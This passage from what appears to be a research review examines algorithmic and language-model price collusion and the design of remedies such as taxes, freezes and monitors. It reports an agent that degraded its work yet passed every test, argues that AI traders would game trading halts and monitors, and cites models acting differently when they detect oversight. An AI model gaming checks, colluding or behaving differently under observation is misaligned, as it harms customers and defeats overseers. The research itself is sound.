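In the early 1990s, American shares traded in eighths of a dollar, and Nasdaq investors traded with competing dealers who each posted prices. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Prices of comparable shares on the New York Stock Exchange used all the eighths. Dealers who use only even eighths can't have a spread narrower than a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again therefore paid at least $250 because of the spread, when a spread of one eighth would have cost $125.

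Christie and Schultz found no innocent explanation that fitted and suspected tacit collusion. Han recounts that they later pointed to a *Los Angeles Times* report from October 1994 that dealers who broke the customary spreads were openly harassed, which suggests punishment. This matters because researchers have found it hard to establish punishment among learning programs. Nasdaq dealers could see each other's quotes, so they knew who had broken the customary spreads.

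Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, and the publicity changed the dealers' behaviour almost at once. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths freely, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The same happened in Intel and Apple on the next trading day. Nearly all the dealers in a share switched together, which is hard to explain if they decided independently.

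In 1996 the Justice Department settled with 24 dealer firms, which agreed to stop coordinating their quotes and to let monitors record a sample of their traders' telephone calls. From January 1997 new rules required dealers to display customers' orders that were better than their own quotes, so ordinary investors could undercut them. Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks*, found that spreads fell by about 30 per cent as the rules took effect.

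The remedies that worked on Nasdaq were exposure, the threat of legal action, and new competitors. Only the last would transfer easily to automated traders. Software has no reputation to lose and makes no telephone calls to record, although its owners might respond to publicity much as the dealers did. Letting outsiders undercut the dealers resembles the models of Han and of Collina and colleagues, in which additional or independent sellers brought prices down. No one tried a transaction tax or a trading suspension on these dealers, so the Nasdaq case can't show how either would have compared.

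### A field test that never took place

In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American exchanges, planned a pilot that could have provided much better evidence on the kind of fees and rebates that Han simulated. One group of shares would have had a much lower cap on fees and another no rebates, while a control group kept the existing rules. The large exchanges sued, and in June 2020 an appeals court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its authority.

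The pilot would have tested Han's simulation more directly than any transaction tax has. The Commission has capped the investor's fee at 0.3 cents a share since 2005, which also limits the rebate. At the time of the pilot, most shares traded in steps of one cent, so the cap equaled 0.3 ticks. Han's more patient programs barely responded to a rebate of 0.2 ticks, though they did respond to 0.5. If real market makers resembled them, the legal cap may have been too low for rebates to make them compete. Shares in the group without rebates should then have had similar spreads to the control group, and investors would have saved the fee. Clearly wider spreads in the group without rebates would have suggested that rebates helped keep spreads narrow. Either result would have concerned only the level of spreads, so the Commission would still have needed evidence of how market makers reacted to one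 another to tell whether any were colluding.

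## What a simulation can show about market design

The cancelled American pilot would have shown how real market makers respond to a change in fees. A simulation can't, because a researcher has chosen its traders, customers and rules. It can still support some useful conclusions, and researchers can correct many of its weaknesses, often with little effort.

### Conclusions that need no real market

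Simulations are most reliable when they show that something can happen. Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can reach high prices without being told to collude, and this holds however rarely it happens outside the laboratory. In a companion study to SWARM, Aiersilan and Savitt describe an agent that cut the cost of its interactions by 98 per cent and did worse work, yet still passed every pass-or-fail test. One such agent is enough to refute the claim that passing those tests guarantees good work.

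Simulations are much better at refuting general claims than at proving them. In Han's simulation, market makers kept their wide spreads when they received a small rebate, which disproves the claim that rebates always make market makers compete. A hundred simulations in which rebates narrowed spreads would not prove that claim, because rebates might not narrow them under a different demand curve.

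A researcher can also rerun a market with the same random draws and change a single assumption, which no exchange can do with a trading day. Tran and Yu used this method to find the cause of their traders' restraint, which disappeared once the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. A designer can then check whether the programs in a real market learn the same way.

When a 10 per cent tax eliminates a fifth of all trade in a simulation, that figure is a forecast for a particular platform only if the simulated traders resemble the platform's users in the ways that matter. Even without that resemblance, the simulation may help a designer decide which rules deserve a field trial.

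### When traders respond to the rule

The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that patterns measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the change. Suppose a monitor looks for simultaneous price changes and, before any freezes begin, flags colluders in 90 per cent of rounds and honest sellers in 5 per cent. Once the operator starts to freeze flagged sellers, the colluders stagger their price changes and are flagged less often. In the earlier example of a joint freeze, the monitor had to flag colluders at least 1.125 times as often as honest sellers for the freeze to deter collusion. If honest sellers are still flagged in 5 per cent of rounds, a freeze of any length would fail to deter collusion once the rate for colluders fell below about 5.6 per cent.

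The scripted agents in SWARM cannot adjust like this, so its results show the effect of a tax or a freeze before traders react to it. To fix this, researchers should use learning agents and keep the rule in force until their behaviour settles. They should also train some agents specifically to exploit the rule, because ordinary learning may not find every loophole in the time available.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that this will be enough for AI traders and argues that the Lucas critique "bites twice". First, AI agents adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do. Second, the usual remedy of building models on goals that stay the same when policy changes fails, because nobody can yet read an AI agent's goals from its internal workings.

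He accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But he argues that, to an AI trader, a halt is "just another specification to game". Such traders could sell even earlier as a halt approached, trigger a halt to shut out a rival, or position themselves for the moment when trading resumes. He is more sceptical of a kill switch for all AI trading. It would interrupt hedges halfway through and remove most of the market's liquidity, and a society that depended on AI trading might be unable to use it. He therefore calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion". He suggests keeping a separate market for human traders, so that essential trade can continue there when the switch is used.

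Brunnermeier presents this as speculation about an extreme scenario and offers no data on halts among AI traders. His objection to a kill switch is also much weaker when the operator freezes only one seller among many, because the others can still serve customers. But a trader could still trigger the freeze against a rival. If a monitor reacts to similar prices, for example, a seller could copy a competitor's prices, hoping the operator will freeze the competitor. A simulation could test for this by rewarding one agent for getting another frozen.

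Running the actual AI agents under the new rule avoids part of the problem, because researchers can observe what the agents do without knowing their goals. Brunnermeier replies that the result may change with the model's version, instructions or tools, so he recommends such simulations for exploring scenarios and stress testing. He also cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected signs of oversight. A model that detects that a simulated market is a test might collude less there than in a real one.

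### Programs that meet as strangers

In most of the simulations with Q-learning, the programs that collude trained together. Programs bought by competing firms would more often have trained separately. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 500 pairs of programs in the kind of pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used. They then matched programs from different pairs for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if sellers change their prices every 15 minutes.

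If the programs stopped learning when they met, two that had not trained together could earn even less than competing sellers would, because each had learned to respond to its previous partner. If they kept learning, the outcome depended on which programs the sellers had chosen. Luo and colleagues therefore treated this choice as a game between two sellers. Each seller picked one of ten combinations of a starting program and a learning speed, and the researchers looked for pairs of choices that neither seller would want to change.

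When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, programs that had trained together could reach a profit index above 0.80. Programs that had not trained together reached about 0.70 in one stable outcome and about 0.50 in another. When one seller's cost was 0.80 and the other's was 1, collusion no longer persisted, because the lower-cost seller did better with a program that competed. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 0.76 with a much larger cost difference, but their programs had trained together.

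The study therefore shows that equal costs and shared training both exaggerate algorithmic collusion, but not that the collusion is merely an artifact of the simulation. The figures also depend on which ten combinations the owners could choose from and on the assumption that each owner knows the other's costs.

A trial could easily overstate the effect of a freeze. Suppose the index is 0.80 before a freeze and 0.50 after the operator replaces the frozen seller with a stranger. The arrival of any stranger might have lowered the index as much, even without a freeze. To separate the two effects, researchers should train the programs apart, match them as strangers before introducing any remedy, and include sellers with unequal costs.

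Luo and colleagues also tested language models, over 50 rounds with only four possible prices. Two versions of GPT-5 mini that had seen records of earlier cooperative play kept prices close to the monopoly level. Without such a record, and with instructions similar to those of Fish and colleagues, the same model charged the competitive price unless the market started at a high one. Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiment because its model was no longer available. Fish and colleagues report that their main results hold for GPT-5.2, so the disagreement may come from the model, the short list of prices or the length of play. Until someone resolves it, a designer should apply a result only to the language model version tested.

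### High prices without collusion

A price above the competitive level is evidence of collusion only if the same traders would reach that level without colluding. Economists usually assume they would, because people reliably reach the competitive level in laboratory markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a famous experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962, using language models in place of people.

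Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded a single good for five rounds. Each trader knew only its own limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. These limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25, so the competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. The traders could see all offers but could not send messages. The table gives the fifth-round results, averaged over ten runs for each model.

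| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

None of the models matched the people, and the smallest came closest. The GPT-5.4 traders mostly improved on each other's offers one cent at a time and waited to trade until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed. Many rounds reached the 300-turn limit before these traders had made the deals available to them.

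Struski and colleagues point out that Agrawal and colleagues had treated both high prices and repeated one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion among language-model sellers. The new results weaken this inference, because traders who are merely slow to agree can produce similar signs. The clearest case is the GPT-5.4 market, where the average price was below $2.00, an outcome sellers are unlikely to have arranged. A third of the possible gains in that market were never realized.

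The Gemini result is more ambiguous. Struski and colleagues did not test whether those sellers were holding out together, so their experiment shows that high prices can be misleading but does not rule out collusion. Smith's figures also appear to come from a single session, and the models might have reached $2.00 with more time.

The solution is to also measure what the same models charge when they cannot collude, for example by giving them new partners and an empty memory every round. This gives a second baseline alongside the theoretical one. In the two-seller pricing market, suppose that a model charges 1.60 when it cannot collude and 1.75 in repeated play. The full 0.28 above the Nash price of 1.47 harms buyers, but a remedy for collusion can be expected to remove only the 0.15 above 1.60. The other 0.13 comes from poor pricing, which a freeze is unlikely to fix.

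### How many runs are enough

Simulated markets vary by chance, so researchers need enough runs to distinguish a remedy's effect from luck. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. The table gives the smallest difference between two conditions that meets this standard, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between runs). The figures come from the usual formula for comparing two averages and assume independent runs.

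| Runs per condition | Smallest detectable difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | Aiersilan and Savitt |
| 7 | 1.6 | Garra |
| 10 | 1.3 | Struski and colleagues |
| 20 | 0.9 | Han |
| 90 | 0.4 | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues |

If the profit index typically varies by 0.20 between runs, five runs per condition will reliably detect a fall from 0.85 to 0.45 but often miss a fall to 0.65. Ninety runs would detect a fall to 0.77. Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect, because only an unusually large difference is statistically significant.

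This makes it hard to interpret a finding of no effect. When Aiersilan and Savitt raised the chance of a random audit from zero to one half, toxicity moved only from 0.2985 to 0.2998. They suggest that audits may already deter as much as they can at low rates, or that the penalties were too weak. But the spread between runs was about 0.01, so five runs could easily have missed a change smaller than about 0.02. Their formula for the spread also gives a figure about a tenth lower than the usual formula does for five runs. Their main experiments all ran on an ordinary laptop, so they could probably have done hundreds of runs.

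Language models are more expensive to run, and adding more runs of the same model has limited benefit. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count all 90 runs in each regime as independent, the chance of seeing such a large fall in the collusion tier by luck is about 5 in a quadrillion. Counting each pairing once raises it to 1 in 32. The second figure is the right one for a designer who wants to know how other models would respond, because a fifteenth run of GPT-5 Mini provides almost no evidence about another company's model.

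With six pairings, the study's test can pass the 5 per cent threshold only if all six move in the same direction. One exception would raise the probability to at least 1 in 16. A study with twelve independent models, each playing copies of itself, could still pass with two exceptions if it used a simple count of directions. Extra money is therefore usually better spent on more models than on more runs.

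### Numbers that nobody has measured

A simulation also needs figures for costs, demand and the monitor's error rates, which researchers usually have to assume. Small changes in these figures can greatly change the results. In the earlier calculation, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 4 per cent lengthened the shortest effective freeze from 4 rounds to 26. Researchers cannot learn from a simulation which rate a real monitor will have.

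The effect of costs is harder to predict. Luo and colleagues found that collusion declined when they lowered both sellers' unit cost from 1 to 0.80, although the sellers then had more profit to share. They attribute the decline to the greater reward for undercutting. *Bubbles, crashes and intermittency in agent based market models* describes an older market model in which the effect of a fee on each trade depends on the model's settings. In the range where the model produces bubbles, a large enough fee prevents a bubble from starting. In another range, raising the fee gradually reduces the share of traders who are active.

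In simulations with language models, the language of the instructions can affect the result. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes simulations by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann in which two language-model sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. The outcome differed between English and Portuguese.

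Researchers can estimate false alarms by running the monitor on sellers known to be competing, and demand from a platform's own sales records. For the other figures, they can try a wide range of values and report where the conclusion changes. Aiersilan and Savitt did this for the weights in their toxicity score and found that the scores shifted but the trade-offs between their rules stayed much the same.

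Testing the whole simulation against a case with a known answer also helps. Struski and colleagues recommend comparing language-model traders with human and theoretical benchmarks wherever researchers use them to represent people. Researchers simulating a transaction tax could first check whether the simulation reproduces what happened in France, where trading fell much more in some groups of shares than in others. If it failed, its forecast for a new tax would deserve little weight. Success would only weakly support its conclusions about collusion, since nobody measured collusion in France.

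### Ways to leave the market

In most of these simulations, traders cannot leave the taxed market. Swedish investors avoided Sweden's transaction tax by trading in London, and an AI agent could switch platforms much faster. A simulation with no untaxed market will therefore overstate the tax's revenue and miss the trade that moves elsewhere. Researchers can fix this by adding a second, untaxed market and letting the agents choose between the two, as Westerhoff and Dieci did for human traders.

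A frozen seller can return under a new name, which limits how much a freeze can cost it. In an earlier example, a sanction had to cost a colluder at least 1,000 to deter it. If a new identity costs 600, the seller can buy one instead of waiting, so a freeze of any length costs it at most 600 and won't deter it. Researchers can vary the price of an identity in a simulation to find the price at which a freeze begins to work.

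Fake identities can also mislead the operator. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) and *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012) study platforms whose users pay each other for services in an artificial currency called scrip. The 2009 paper finds that a user's first few extra identities bring a significant benefit, while later ones add little. In one market studied in the 2012 paper, more money per user made everyone better off until the average passed about 10.25 units, after which the system crashed. Suppose 1,000 users hold 10 units each and some of them open 50 extra accounts between them. If the operator mistakes these accounts for newcomers and issues 10 units to each, the average rises to 10.5 units per real user. That would be enough to cause a crash if the extra accounts had not changed the limit.

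*Manipulating Scrip Systems* also finds that when prices are fixed, users who pool their scrip tend to benefit outsiders as well as themselves, because a member who runs out can keep buying. A freeze aimed at every cooperating group would prevent this benefit.

Replacement also matters, because a market operator may admit a new seller while the old one is frozen. Cahyono's experiments suggest that a newcomer can learn to collude or can start with an even higher price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list the lack of entry and exit as a limitation of their own market. Entry and exit are fairly simple to add to a simulation, but the researcher must then decide how many newcomers are waiting and what they already know.

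### The case for simulating anyway

Simulation is worth using despite these obstacles because real trials are difficult. Trials are expensive, they expose real customers to rules that may harm them, and a court can stop them, as one stopped the American pilot. Even a completed trial may leave collusion unmeasured, as happened with the European taxes. In a simulation, the researcher knows every seller's cost and can calculate the competitive price exactly.

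Simulation can also eliminate bad rules early because it takes little time and computing. Before an operator tried a trading halt on customers, for instance, an afternoon of computing could show that it protects a cartel. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened their own rules similarly, running a few trials of each candidate, discarding those that failed to reduce severe market division, and trying the best of the rest on a second family of models. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project recommends simulation to competition authorities for the same reason, as a way to test theories of harm before the harm reaches real markets.

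Simulation has a further advantage in markets of AI agents, because the language model in the simulation can be the same one that will trade in the real market, whereas a program can only approximate a human trader. The model's instructions, tools and customers may still differ, although a platform could copy many of these from its own records.

Screening by simulation can reject a good rule, as it could if a designer judged a tax by SWARM's scripted agents. A simulation can justify discarding a rule only if it includes whatever the rule is supposed to act on. If the rule then fails under favourable conditions, there is little reason to try it in the field. If it succeeds, a reasonable next step is a small trial rather than applying the rule to a whole market.

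### A study that would answer the question

No study described so far varied a transaction tax and a participant freeze together among learning agents known to collude. The following design would do so, using the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues with four sellers rather than two, so that a freeze leaves competitors in the market. Each seller would face one of four treatments.

| Treatment | Warnings | Freezes |
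|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | None | None |
| Warnings only | When the monitor flags a seller | None |
| Random freezes | When the monitor flags a seller | As many and as long as under triggered freezes, but at random times and on random sellers |
| Triggered freezes | When the monitor flags a seller | On the flagged seller |

Researchers would run all four treatments with no tax and again with a tax of 0.10 per unit, making eight conditions. Each row of the table adds one element to the row above it. If warnings alone lower prices as much as triggered freezes do, the operator does not need to stop anyone from trading. If random freezes work as well as triggered ones, the benefit comes from interrupting the sellers, and accurate detection adds nothing. These comparisons would settle the question that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues left open by bundling their sanctions.

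The sellers should include Q-learning programs and at least a dozen language models from different developers. Q-learning programs can't read a warning, so it would be encoded in the market state they observe. All sellers should train or practise separately, meet as strangers and have unequal costs in half of the markets. The remedy should be in place from the start in some runs and introduced after prices have risen in others, since collusion can outlast the reward that created it. A further set of runs, in which sellers get new partners each round and remember nothing from earlier rounds, would show what each model charges when it cannot collude.

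The main outcome would be the price compared with its Nash benchmark. The benchmark must change with the tax and the number of active sellers. The figures below assume that every seller has a unit cost of 1. Surplus is measured per hundred potential customers per round.

| Active sellers | Tax per unit | Nash price | Monopoly price | Total surplus under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 134.5 |
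| 3 | 0 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 127.2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 2.08 | 134.2 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.47 | 2.03 | 126.6 |

If a researcher kept 1.33 as the benchmark throughout, perfectly competitive taxed sellers would appear to be 14 per cent of the way to the monopoly price. The second outcome would be total surplus, so an instrument that lowered prices by stopping too much trade would not count as a success. Freezing one of four competing sellers reduces total surplus by a little over 5 per cent while the freeze lasts.

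The monitor must not use the same outcomes that researchers use to judge the result. In SWARM, toxicity both triggered the freeze and measured its success, and the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had a similar overlap. Here the monitor could track only how each seller responds when a rival changes its price, while the researchers judge the result by price levels and surplus. They would first measure the monitor's errors on scripted cartels and on scripted competitors whose prices move together because their costs do.

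For the Q-learning programs, 64 runs per condition would be enough to detect a change of 0.10 in the profit index if the index typically varies by 0.20 between runs. Testing whether a freeze works better alongside a tax takes about twice as many runs per condition, because it compares four conditions instead of two. Each language model should be tested under all eight conditions and counted as one observation. With twelve models, the study could detect an average change of about 0.9 times the spread in how the models respond.

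After these runs, the researchers would repeat the most promising conditions with an untaxed second market, new identities that agents can buy, and agents trained to exploit the monitor. They should publish in advance which results would justify a field trial. A sensible rule for freezes is that triggered freezes must lower prices more than both warnings and random freezes do, and must produce a higher total surplus than no enforcement. A tax would need to bring prices closer to the taxed Nash price and raise total surplus, including tax revenue, above its level without the tax.
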